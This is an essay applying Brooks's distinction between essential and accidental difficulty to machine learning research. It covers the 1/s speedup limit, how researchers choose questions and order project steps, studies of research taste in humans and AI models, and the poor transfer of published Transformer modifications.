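# Essential difficulties of machine learning research that better tools do not remove

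## What makes a difficulty of research essential

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program learns its behavior from data, whereas in older methods a programmer wrote out the rules. Researchers try to improve the program's design, the data, and the procedures for learning from it, and to better understand the programs that result. Most of the work is experimental. Someone has an idea, writes the code to try it, runs it for hours or weeks of computer time, and checks whether the measured results improved.

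Much of the labor of machine learning research is engineering, and AI agents have quickly made engineering much less work. An AI agent is a language model that plans, writes and runs code, reads the results and continues over many steps. In *The Mythical Agent Month* (2026), the programmer Wes McKinney reports producing large amounts of software in a language McKinney has never written by hand. If writing code takes almost no effort, some of what made research hard is gone, but some presumably remains. The usual terms for these two kinds of difficulty come from a 1986 essay about software.

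### Brooks's distinction

Fred Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, divided the difficulties of building software into essence and accident, terms he took from Aristotle. Essential difficulties belong to the nature of software itself, while accidental ones accompany its production at present but don't have to. Brooks saw a program as a set of interlocking concepts that stays the same whatever programming language expresses it. He argued that the hard part of building software is specifying, designing and testing those concepts, not expressing them in code.

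Brooks saw the history of programming as a series of successes in removing accidental difficulties. High-level languages freed programmers from thinking about registers and bits, and most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. Time-sharing let people run a program immediately, so they no longer lost their train of thought while waiting for a batch job. Each of these gains had a limit. For example, once a computer responds within about a tenth of a second, people stop noticing the delay, and a faster response brings no further benefit.

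In research, an essential difficulty comes from the problem itself and would remain even if all the surrounding work took no effort. An accidental difficulty comes from the present tools and procedures, and better ones can remove it. While Brooks's programmer has to decide what to build, a researcher has to find out something that nobody yet knows. The essential part of research therefore includes learning facts about the world, and clear thinking about design may not be enough to discover them.

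### The 1/s limit

Brooks attached a piece of arithmetic to the distinction. Let s be the share of total working time that a new tool leaves untouched, and let the tool make everything else k times faster. The job now takes s + (1 − s)/k of the time it took before, so

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

As k grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and the speedup approaches its upper limit, 1/s. If s = 0.5 and a tool does the other half of the job ten times faster, the job takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the old time, a speedup of about 1.8. An infinitely fast tool would raise the speedup to 2. Brooks likewise argued that unless accidental work takes up more than nine-tenths of all effort, eliminating it entirely will not make anyone ten times as productive.

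The formula is Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967 and originally described computers with many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to AI agents, treating the novel part of a task as the share that agents cannot speed up. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), on agents in hardware design, gives an example in which writing the design takes 20% of a project and an agent does it 20 times faster. The whole project becomes only 1.235 times faster.

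| Share left untouched (s) | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Limit, 1/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The quality of a tool matters enormously when s is small but hardly at all when s is large, and people who have thought about s for years disagree widely about its size. Brooks believed in 1986 that conceptual work already took most of the time, and in 1995 he put the accidental part at about half or less, which limits the combined speedup from all future tools to roughly a factor of two. The programmer James Bennett, in *Let’s talk about LLMs* (2026), would be surprised if even that much accidental work remained in many mature areas of programming. Dan Luu, in *Against essential and accidental complexity* (2020, updated 2022), finds it unbelievable that the essential part of one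 recent task could have exceeded 1%, which would put the limit above a factor of a hundred. All three rely on experience and judgment, and none of them measured how long the work took.

### Luu's objection

Luu questions how anyone could know s. The task with the 1% figure was a set of queries about how a company's software used its computers. Each query used about a year of processor time but finished in minutes because it ran on many machines at once. Luu estimates that one such query in 1986 would have tied up about ten Cray-2 supercomputers, and by one count only 27 were ever made. Nobody in 1986 listed this among the accidental difficulties of programming, because nobody would have thought to try it. An estimate of s based on the tasks people currently do therefore leaves out every task they don't attempt because of present friction.

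The other half of the objection concerns tools. Brooks reviewed each available kind and judged it either exhausted or unpromising. He thought the big gains from programming languages were over, shortly before scripting languages and languages that manage memory automatically took over most programming. He also doubted that programmers could make use of much faster machines. Luu's best counterexample is version control, a type of tool that Brooks had not considered and that offered an order-of-magnitude improvement. The team that built Windows 2000 had some 5,000 people but could merge only about 100 changes into the product on a good day, because its version control system could not properly handle parallel copies of the code.

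The 1% figure probably doesn't carry over to research. Luu's examples are jobs such as parsing logs and plotting resource use, where the person already knows what they want to find out, and one would expect most of the difficulty in such jobs to be accidental. The warning carries over better. If a difficulty has outlasted every tool so far, that is weak evidence that it is essential, because the right tool may not exist yet. Calling it essential requires an argument about the problem itself.

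The 1/s limit assumes a fixed task, but people rarely keep the task fixed when they save time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites Gustafson's law of 1988, under which people use extra capacity to do more work in the same time instead of the same work sooner. If code took no effort to write, a researcher might try forty variants of an idea where two used to be the practical maximum, and the formula does not measure what the other thirty-eight are worth. *The Novelty Bottleneck* treats all the extra work as routine, so in its model that work adds nothing to the exploration of new ground. This follows from how the model defines novelty, but it seems too strong for a field in which trying many variants sometimes leads to a discovery.

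Engineers used to build a computer vision system as a long pipeline of hand-designed stages, and designing the stages was the essential work. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, made most of those stages unnecessary. In the letter *Reducing Essential Complexity*, the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng counts this as a reduction in essential complexity, because it changed what people design rather than just helping them express a design they already had. If he is right, a difficulty can be essential to one approach and absent from the next. For example, the difficulty of choosing image features seemed permanent but wasn't. Researchers using any approach still have to determine whether one system recognizes faces better than another.

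### One turn of machine learning research

To see what s might consist of in this field, it helps to follow one small project. The numbers here are invented.

A researcher works on language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text. They choose to study whether a small model could learn as much from less text. They decide to try showing the model easy texts first and hard ones later. They write code that scores each text for difficulty and sorts the collection.

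The next step is a training run, one complete pass through the learning process. The computer shows the model a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted it, adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. The measure of error is called the loss, and it is low when the model gave high probability to the words that came next. The researcher must fix some settings beforehand because the learning process does not adjust them. These settings, called hyperparameters, include the size of the model and how large each adjustment should be. The researcher must also fix the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator and so determines the model's initial state and, usually, the order in which it sees the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with slightly different losses.

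Researchers measure computing use in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is an hour of work by one GPU, the type of chip that does most of this computing. A run that takes eight GPUs a full day uses 192 GPU-hours. Comparing sorted with shuffled text, at three seeds each, takes six runs and 1,152 GPU-hours. The sorted texts give an average loss of 3.02 and the shuffled ones 3.05. The researcher then has to decide what to do next, such as trying a larger model, changing the definition of "easy", looking for a bug, or dropping the idea.

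*Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, breaks this process down much more finely. Named after the US government's database of occupations, it divides the work of a frontier AI company into six phases, which Envisioning's glossary entry on the project, *O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), lists as decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. In the example, picking the question and the idea would fall under "decide", working out the six-run comparison under "design", and the sorting code under "build". "Run" includes watching training runs for trouble, keeping large clusters of machines healthy, and keeping finished models available to the public. The phases are divided into more than sixty tasks, each rated from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement). The ratings are the staff's own judgment, and Epoch AI calls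 them quite subjective. The list is useful mainly for tempering enthusiasm when an AI system's score on some test goes up, because one can ask which of the tasks the test resembled.

Real projects do not go through the phases in order. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight researchers and engineers, who described nested loops, in which a bug or odd result partway through leads to a new round of guessing a cause and testing the guess. One participant expected about five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex method. All eight said that engineering and debugging took a great deal of time. Six stressed that planning and choosing the idea mattered enormously, though these seemed to take little dedicated time. The interviews predate current agents, so their account of how researchers spend their time is out of date. They still show that a step can matter much more than the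 time it takes suggests, so it is a mistake to read s directly off a timesheet.

Brooks's equation gives the time of a task as the sum, over its parts, of how often each part occurs multiplied by how long it takes. Suppose one turn of the research loop takes ten days: one to choose the idea, five to write the code, and four to run it and study the results. If one idea in ten works, a success takes 100 days on average. If writing the code took no time, a success would take 50 days. A researcher who chose ideas twice as well would also need 50 days, with no change in coding speed, because each success would take five turns instead of ten. Choosing takes only a tenth of the time in this example, but improving it saves this much because each bad choice means repeating the whole loop.

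### Three questions to ask of a difficulty

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names two real-world bottlenecks that tests of AI research ability tend to miss: researchers have to manage ambiguous goals, and it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm actually improved the model. Better coding tools do not obviously help with either. Yet they are hard for different reasons, and "essential" is too coarse a word to show it. Three questions separate the cases:

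1. Would the difficulty remain if code were free and instant?
2. Would it remain for the most skilled researcher imaginable?
3. Can only running the experiment supply the missing information?

If we suppose that code takes no effort to write, the engineering difficulties disappear. A fault in the program that sorts the texts, for example, is an accidental difficulty that perfect coding tools would remove. Present agents only approximate that ideal. McKinney finds that they produce accidental difficulty of their own, and that once a project nears 100,000 lines they begin to struggle with the bloat they have created. One of Owen's participants held that when the work is really new, writing the code oneself and noticing every decision along the way is part of doing good research. If so, effortless code could leave researchers understanding less about their own experiments, though writing the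 code is only one way to gain that understanding.

The imaginary researcher has read everything, forgets nothing and makes no errors of reasoning, but has no access to results that nobody has yet produced. The reason for imagining such a person comes from Brooks, who thought that great software designers were almost ten times better than average ones, and that good methods could be taught but would not close the gap. So some of the difficulties that remain after tools improve are much easier for some people than for others, and those difficulties are at least partly due to a shortage of skill.

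Brooks argued in the same essay that clients cannot fully specify a modern software product before someone has built versions of it and they have tried them. Similarly, in machine learning, when no one can derive a fact about training from what is already known, even a perfect researcher has to wait for a run to learn it. Skill may reduce the number of runs, perhaps by a lot, but not to zero.

Some difficulties would remain if writing code took no effort, but would disappear for a perfect researcher. Suppose there are twenty candidate changes to a model, and fifteen are bound to fail for reasons that a full reading of the literature and a page of algebra would reveal. If code took no effort, an average researcher could have all twenty ready in a morning, but testing them would take 23,040 GPU-hours at the same compute per test as in the earlier comparison. A perfect researcher would discard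 the fifteen and use 5,760 GPU-hours to test the other five, which can only be judged by running them. No compiler or programming language would save the remaining 17,280 GPU-hours, because the saving depends on the researcher's knowledge and reasoning.

Whether that mind has to be human is a separate question, though discussions of Brooks often confuse the two. According to *The Specification Paradox* (2026), which applies his distinction to AI coding tools, these tools reduce accidental complexity, but understanding the problem and validating the result still depend largely on human expertise. That may be true of the tools, but it doesn't follow from the distinction, which concerns where a difficulty comes from, not who can overcome it. Brooks himself expected the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that applied rules drawn from human specialists, to give beginners the benefit of the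 best programmers' judgment. An AI agent that acquired research taste, meaning skill in choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing conclusions from their results, would do the same on a larger scale. McKinney thinks design and taste are now the binding constraint in software, but hesitates to bet on whether agents will remain weak at them. Such an agent could reject the fifteen hopeless candidates as well as any person, but it would still have to run the other five.

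## Choosing which question to work on

The researcher who sorted texts from easy to hard made the largest decision of the project before writing any code, by choosing to ask whether a small model could learn as much from less text. Someone with the same skills and GPUs could have studied why models make arithmetic mistakes, or how to make training runs crash less often. If the question was poor, six flawless runs and a clear result would still be of little use.

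### Importance and a way to begin

The mathematician Richard Hamming gave the best-known account of problem choice in his 1986 talk *You and Your Research*. He thought that people who don't work on important problems are unlikely to do important work, and that the average scientist plays it safe. He counted a problem as important only if someone had a "reasonable attack" on it, meaning a plausible way to begin. He therefore excluded time travel, teleportation and antigravity, despite the enormous consequences they would have. He estimated that most great scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind, and drop everything else when a new idea bears on one of them.

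Under this definition, a problem can become important as soon as somebody finds a workable approach to it. Better tools therefore affect the choice of question. Dan Luu's queries, which each used a year of processor time, would have failed Hamming's test in 1986 but passed it easily thirty years later.

A researcher also has to ask what an answer would change. If the sorted texts do help, a company that has more text than it can train on would probably carry on as before, while a group building a model for a language with few written texts might redo its whole plan. If every possible result would lead everyone to the same next step, the answer has no practical value.

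Guides for newcomers to machine learning give similar advice. In *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research*, first written in 2017 for an OpenAI fellowship program, Schulman (2020) considers choosing the right problems even more important than raw technical skill. He writes that ideas are easy to come by, so there is no shame in taking them from other people, and the skill lies in deciding which to pursue.

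Schulman also distinguishes idea-driven from goal-driven research. In idea-driven research, someone reads a paper on how to do X and thinks of a way to do X better. In goal-driven research, someone pictures a new ability that AI systems could have and solves whatever problems stand in the way. Schulman prefers goal-driven research. *chase capability*, an intern's account of a month spent watching goal-driven work on biology models at the Arc Institute, also favors it, though one month in one place is thin support. Competition is a better argument for it, because everyone who reads the paper on X can have the same next idea, and AI agents that write the code in an afternoon shorten the race to publish it. A goal that few people share faces less of this competition, provided there is a plausible way to reach it.

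### Which step to do first

Researchers rarely settle on a question permanently. They can discover partway through a project that the question was hopeless, and it is much better to discover this in the first few days than after several weeks. Jacob Steinhardt's essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* treats a project as a series of steps, each of which may fail, and recommends starting with the steps that yield the most information per unit of time.

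In this example with invented numbers, the project on sorted texts has three steps and ends if any of them fails.

| Step | Days | Chance of failure | Chance of failure per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether two ways of scoring difficulty agree | 1 | 30% | 30% |
| Compare sorted and shuffled text on a tiny model | 4 | 60% | 15% |
| Build a scorer that can handle the whole collection | 10 | 5% | 0.5% |

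The researcher always does the first step, does the next one only if the first succeeds, and so on. In the order of the table, the expected time until the project either fails or finishes is

1 + (0.7 × 4) + (0.7 × 0.4 × 10) = 6.6 days.

In the reverse order it is

10 + (0.95 × 4) + (0.95 × 0.4 × 1) = 14.2 days.

The chance that all three steps succeed is about 27% in either order, but the average work per success is about 25 days if the researcher starts at the top of the table and about 53 days if they start at the bottom. Many people would still start at the bottom, because building the scorer is almost sure to work and feels like progress.

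To derive the general rule, consider two neighboring steps, A and B, that take times a and b and fail with probabilities f and g. Doing A first takes an average of a + (1 − f)b, and doing B first takes an average of b + (1 − g)a. The first sum is smaller exactly when f/a is greater than g/b, so the best order runs from the highest chance of failure per day to the lowest. Starting with the riskiest step is a decent approximation. Here it would take 7.2 days, slightly more than the best order, because it puts a four-day test ahead of a one-day check. The rule assumes that the steps can go in any order and that they fail independently, which is often untrue.

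If an AI agent could build the scorer in one day, the best order would take 4.1 days and the worst 5.2. Faster engineering thus means that bad planning wastes much less time. But somebody still has to judge the failure chances in the table, and the calculation doesn't take into account whether anyone cares about the question.

### The argument that the difficulty is irreducible

People and machines get better at most things by trying something, seeing a score and adjusting. Programmers call the simplest version hill-climbing, which means making a small change, keeping it if the score rises, and repeating. There is no score for generating candidate hypotheses or deciding what evidence would settle a question, and *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) points out that an agent cannot do either by hill-climbing.

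Researchers use substitutes such as paper counts and citations, with mixed results. In *Practicing AI research*, an AI researcher recalls first aiming to get as many papers as possible into conferences, and blames that goal for some incremental work in 2021. The researcher also finds citations a bit shallow as a goal and admits having no perfect system.

Researchers also have to wait a long time to find out whether they chose well. If it takes five years to learn whether a question was worth asking, a forty-year career has room for only eight such lessons in a row, while a programmer can get eight test results in a morning. By then, the field may also have changed so much that the lesson no longer applies.

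The value of a question also depends on what other people do later. Much of the present value of neural network research from the 1980s and 1990s comes from chips that engineers designed for video games and from the huge amount of text that people put online for unrelated reasons. A careful study of how to train one type of network loses most of its value if everyone abandons that type. The perfect researcher of the previous section, who has read everything and never reasons badly, could not foresee such developments. Running the experiment wouldn't reveal them either, because they depend on decisions other people haven't made yet.

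The argument from delay is probably weaker than it looks, because researchers can learn from old questions in the literature whose outcomes are already known, without waiting years to see how their own choices turn out. *TastyBench* turns this record into a score to test whether language models can predict which approaches will succeed. It counts a paper's citations in successive periods, fits a straight line, and ranks papers by the line's slope. However, citations follow fashion as well as merit, and a model may have learned during training which papers became famous.

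The dependence on other people is harder to overcome, but it doesn't favor human researchers over AI systems. If nobody can foresee what the field will do, even the best human judge is guessing, and an AI system that guesses equally well is at no disadvantage.

### How far experts agree

If some people are good at recognizing valuable research, they should agree with one another more often than chance. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, tested this in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues' summary, about half of the variation in review scores was subjective, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of acceptance decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

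The last two figures are consistent. Suppose each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100, and they disagree about 25. Then each committee accepted about 12 or 13 papers that the other rejected, which is half of its acceptances. Two committees choosing at random would disagree about 37 or 38 papers, and each would reject three-quarters of the other's choices. The actual committees agreed more than they would have by chance, but were still far from full agreement.

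Some of this noise is accidental. Kirgis and colleagues describe a review system in which submissions have grown exponentially and papers often go to reviewers who lack the relevant expertise. But the reviewers had finished papers with results, while someone choosing a question has only a plan, which is presumably harder to judge.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) directly tested judgments of research plans in AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm. They asked 10 researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field to score 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5. Before any discussion, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

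The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Among judgments that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion, agreement with people outside the conversation rose to 68%, but agreement on less confident judgments remained close to chance. Baig and colleagues found that some disagreements were substantive, such as whether a technique would work at all, while others arose because somebody had misread the proposal. They estimate that researchers agree 77% of the time on the 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart.

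So skilled judges do seem able to perceive differences in quality, but mainly when those differences are large. The choice between two decent proposals may be close to arbitrary, and much of the skill may be in avoiding bad ones. Agreement among judges is also imperfect evidence that they are right, because ten researchers from the same small field can share a fashion, and a dissenter may turn out to have judged better than the rest.

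### How AI systems do at choosing

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described three levels of task, which roughly follow an employee's career at the company:

- **Executing a task.** Someone else has specified the work, such as repairing a broken export button.
- **Designing an approach.** The employee gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method.
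- **Choosing goals.** The employee decides which problems deserve attention, such as what the team should build next quarter.

Anthropic says its AI model Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, and that in engineering it no longer needs people to supply the method. It also says "large performance gaps" remain when Claude has to choose goals. The numbers in Anthropic's essay mostly concern the first two abilities. On the most open-ended coding tasks, for example, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier, as judged by another copy of Claude. The essay gives no such figure for choosing what a team should build next quarter, so the claim of a large gap rests mainly on the company's own impression. When Anthropic demonstrated agents running an open-ended safety project from start to finish, people still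 picked the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents by Epoch AI's six phases of research work. It measured the output in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Every category grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs then rose notably. High-level planning remained a minimal share.

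That last result is easy to overinterpret, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence while the project's code may take a hundred thousand tokens. Planning would therefore be a small share of the total even if agents did all of it. The figure also reflects what researchers choose to delegate, and people may keep the decisions about direction because they enjoy them or are accountable for them. A more informative measure would be how often a team's next project began as an agent's suggestion. OpenAI does say that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

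OpenAI staff interviewed for a November report still criticized the agents' research judgment, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). The same article gives Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so a person still decided what to ask for.

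Outside the AI companies, AI already has some influence on which questions scientists consider. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. When exploring broad directions, the scientists often asked it to propose what to investigate. When working toward a specific research question, they usually supplied the question themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. This suggests that AI adds to the questions scientists consider, and scientists choose which to pursue.

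Baig and colleagues tested how well models choose between research proposals, using 92 pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the proposal that researchers preferred 60% of the time, compared with 77% for researchers. Every other model was statistically indistinguishable from chance, including some that lead on general tests of agents. Part of the problem was superficial, as swapping the order of two proposals shifted a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the prompt that had inspired it, despite instructions not to. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and the models date from August or earlier.

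### SnyderBench

The most detailed comparison of designing a study with choosing its question comes from political science. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, to propose causal studies of American politics. Each proposal had to pair an important question with a design that could answer it. The 15 attempts per model yielded more than 260 usable proposals. As examples of good taste, Hall and Myers gave the models summaries of 22 papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, Hall's former advisor.

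Doctoral candidates and AI models then graded pairs of proposals without knowing their origin. In each pair, one proposal came from a model and the other was a condensed version of a highly cited Snyder paper. The graders chose which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which study would teach more about something important if nobody yet knew the answer.

The models' research designs improved abruptly. GPT-4 beat Snyder's papers only 9% of the time, and its successors did little better for nearly two years. They tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which cannot separate the effect of the policy from whatever led those states to adopt it. From January 2026, almost all new models beat the published papers. They had learned to look for natural experiments, situations where events divide people into groups almost as an experimenter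 would.

The choice of question did not improve in the same way. *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the test, gives scores for individual models. GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of comparisons on design, but no OpenAI model won even half of its comparisons on questions, and GPT-6.2 Astra did worse on questions than some weaker models. Only Anthropic's Fable 5.1 chose significantly better questions than those in Snyder's papers. Its successor, Fable 5.2, did not, and because the test included 19 models, the one success may be due to chance.

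Hall and Myers acknowledge that their human graders showed no consistent agreement about the quality of questions, which complicates the result. They suggest that quality may not be a meaningful concept in a field like theirs, or that people may value a question partly because a person came up with it. But graders could disagree about individual pairs and still prefer Snyder's questions on average. If two graders each favor Snyder's question 60% of the time, independently of one another, they will agree on only 52% of pairs, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Over hundreds of comparisons, the preference for Snyder's questions would still be clear, even if the graders couldn't say which particular questions were good.

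It is unclear how far this result applies to machine learning. The comparison set one leading scholar's most cited papers, chosen with decades of hindsight, against every usable attempt by the models. An ordinary researcher's typical question would have been easier to beat. Machine learning also has many questions whose importance is fairly obvious, such as whether a change lowers the loss for the same compute, and Hall and Myers call AI research the much cleaner field. The size of the gap in SnyderBench is therefore weak evidence about AI research, but its direction is more believable because Anthropic reports the same order in its own work, with models better at execution and design than at choosing goals. Kirgis and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they gave agents the questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents succeeded at the engineering but not at the research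 judgment.

### Whether taste is one more skill to learn

Anthropic replies that AI systems may fail at research taste for a time and then get good at it. The company compares it to explaining why a joke is funny or solving linguistic riddles, which earlier models did badly. It also concedes that it is unclear whether present training methods can produce the judgment needed to choose problems.

The jump in SnyderBench's design scores supports the reply, since two years of flat scores did not help observers predict the third. Fable 5's score on the safety proposals also rose with more reasoning time, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest, which suggests that the task can be reasoned about. When Anthropic tested models on moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, newer models more often suggested a better next step, though choosing a step within a project is a narrower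 problem than choosing the project. One OpenAI researcher quoted by The Rundown AI expressed "no confidence" that their edge in ideas would last.

One objection to this reply is that jokes and riddles come with plenty of examples on which most people agree. Training needs some such signal, and the signal for choosing a research question is poor. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) describes training models to write research plans by rewarding them according to a scoring guide. The models receive the aims of the research as part of the task, so this trains them to design research rather than to choose the question. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports "early signs" of research taste in Faraday, a model that the startup Inherent trained to supervise a stronger model's scientific work, but also calls taste hard to quantify.

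Another answer, from Anthropic, is that most progress doesn't require much taste. Between rare breakthroughs, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, so they get their next question from the latest failure. This is probably true of much research at large AI companies, but much less true of the decision to abandon one approach for another.

Better scores on tests like those of Baig and colleagues would usefully show that models can predict what researchers prefer, but a model with better taste than the researchers would lose points whenever it was right and they were wrong. A more convincing experiment would have experienced researchers and an AI system each choose a set of questions, give all the questions to the same agents with the same compute, and ask judges who don't know who chose each question which results other people went on to use. Suppose 10% of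 the researchers' questions and 20% of the system's prove useful. The experiment would need about 200 questions from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold. If each question took 1,152 GPU-hours, as in the earlier comparison, all 400 would take about 460,000 GPU-hours, which a large company could afford. The judges would still have to wait a few years for other people to use the results.

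## Predicting which idea will work

Once the researcher has decided to study how a small model could learn more from less text, they need an idea to try. They could sort the texts from easy to hard, and in an afternoon they could write down nineteen other ideas, such as removing near-duplicates or showing the best texts twice. The perfect researcher in the first section rejected fifteen of twenty candidates by reasoning alone. Real researchers may be much worse at this, and they have to do a set of training runs for each bad idea they fail to reject.

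### Why results are hard to foresee

Engineers can calculate whether a bridge will carry a load before it is built, but nobody has a comparable formula for how a new idea will change a neural network's final loss. Each adjustment in a training run starts from the model left by the previous one, so the effect of a change builds up over the run, and researchers can usually learn what it is only by training the model. Some regularities hold, such as that a larger model trained on more text of the same kind usually reaches a lower loss. But these regularities describe what happens when the same design is scaled up, and they are little help in predicting how a different design will perform.

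Researchers often cannot tell from theory whether an idea will help or hurt, let alone by how much. For example, there are reasonable arguments both for and against training a language model on easy texts first. The model might learn basic grammar before it is trained on anything complicated, but it would also spend the period when it changes fastest on unrepresentative texts.

In a Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, attention determines how much each word draws on the words before it. Standard attention gives the earlier words weights that add up to 1. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu et al., 2026) tested two replacements without this constraint. Sigmoid attention, which weighs each word independently, cut average accuracy on 12 language tests from 48.3% to 32.2%, the worst result in the study. Softpick, which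 sets all below-average weights to zero, raised accuracy to 49.2%, the best result. Zhao and colleagues point out that Softpick still lets the model focus sharply on a single word. That may well be why it works, but a researcher would have needed this explanation before the experiment to choose between the two.

Changes also interact. Most training schedules make each adjustment smaller as the run goes on, so if the hard texts come last, the model sees them when it is learning least from each batch. Sorting might therefore fail under the usual schedule and succeed under another. Zhao and colleagues' results probably include an interaction too. Two changes to attention, QK-Norm and Selective Attention, raised accuracy by 0.53 and 0.45 percentage points respectively when used separately. Together they would have raised it by 0.98 points if their effects added up, but they raised it by only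 0.23. The shortfall is about twice what seed noise would typically produce, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

Researchers cannot test every combination of changes. Twenty optional changes form 190 pairs and 1,048,576 combinations. At 192 GPU-hours per run, as in the first section's example, running each pair once would take 36,480 GPU-hours.

### Published improvements that did not carry over

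People who have already tested an idea are presumably best placed to know whether it works. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) examined how well such knowledge transfers to other settings. They rebuilt more than 40 Transformer variants, mostly from published papers, in one codebase and compared them with the original design. The baseline had 223 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They kept the hyperparameters almost entirely fixed.

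Most of the modifications brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mainly small changes, such as a different formula for each artificial neuron's output, or designs that used more parameters or ran more slowly. Some modifications that had been developed in the same codebase Narang and colleagues were using also helped. This suggests that an idea's success can depend on details of the surrounding program that researchers don't think to report.

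Narang and colleagues considered more mundane explanations. They might have implemented the modifications incorrectly, so they wrote to the creators of 12 of them. All six who replied confirmed that the implementation was correct. The codebase might also have been unusual, but one of the Transformer's inventors had written its Transformer implementation, and other groups had obtained leading results with the codebase.

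Another explanation was that each modification needed its own hyperparameters. To test this, Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer, which had started with a loss of 2.40, against 2.182 for the original Transformer. Only two of the 25 improved on the starting point, and the best reached 2.265. They take this as a sign of how hard tuning is, and argue that a useful improvement shouldn't depend on it. Still, tuning closed about three-fifths of the gap. The fixed settings probably favored the original design, and some of the modifications may have failed because they weren't run with the right settings.

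Five years later, Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with 19 other modifications and models of 1.2 billion parameters. Six modifications scored above the baseline by more than twice the seed noise, six scored below it by more than twice the seed noise, and seven were indistinguishable from it. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, two improvements and five harmful changes remained, and a larger model with one of the two improvements failed to train at all. The largest gain was 0.9 percentage points, and the largest loss was 16.1.

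So about one in ten of these ideas clearly helped, although all of them had looked good enough for someone to publish or use. Zhao and colleagues chose the set to cover different parts of the network, so the proportion may not hold for the whole literature. It also depends on the baseline, because each successful idea becomes part of the standard design that the next one has to improve on. Two of the small changes that helped in 2021, SwiGLU and RMS normalization, were part of the 2026 baseline.

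### Choosing the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested how well research outcomes can be predicted in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, removed the results from the descriptions, and asked which method had performed better on most of the paper's tests. They recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with text, to judge 45 pairs on topics they knew. Five researchers judged each pair, and each spent about nine minutes on it.

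The majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than tossing a coin. The researchers also hardly agreed with one another. An individual's answer matched the majority of their group 75% of the time, but if five people tossed coins, each would match the majority 69% of the time. The researchers who scored the safety proposals in Baig and colleagues' study also began with agreement near chance, but they were judging quality, on which opinions can reasonably differ, whereas each question here had a correct answer.

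Language models without special training did about as badly. Wen and colleagues then trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs with known winners and gave it a tool for finding related papers. This system scored 77% on 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea newer than the model's own training data. The descriptions therefore contain information that predicts the outcome, and a model can learn to use it from examples. Wen and colleagues checked for shortcuts, such as a preference for newer methods or longer descriptions, and found only slight biases, though they could not rule out others.

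The comparison with human experts is uncertain because it used only 45 pairs. The system got 29 right (64.4%) and the experts' majority vote got 22, a gap that could easily be luck. On 33 unpublished ideas, the system got 21 right (63.6%), and guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The 77% figure is much more reliable because the test was larger, but that test compared published ideas with rivals from the same paper. Authors and reviewers had already filtered those ideas, which is not true of the rough ideas a researcher has to choose between.

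A follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), trained a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, to predict the winner on each benchmark separately. This is usually what a researcher wants to know, since one idea can beat another on one benchmark and lose to it on a different one.

### Ideas before and after execution

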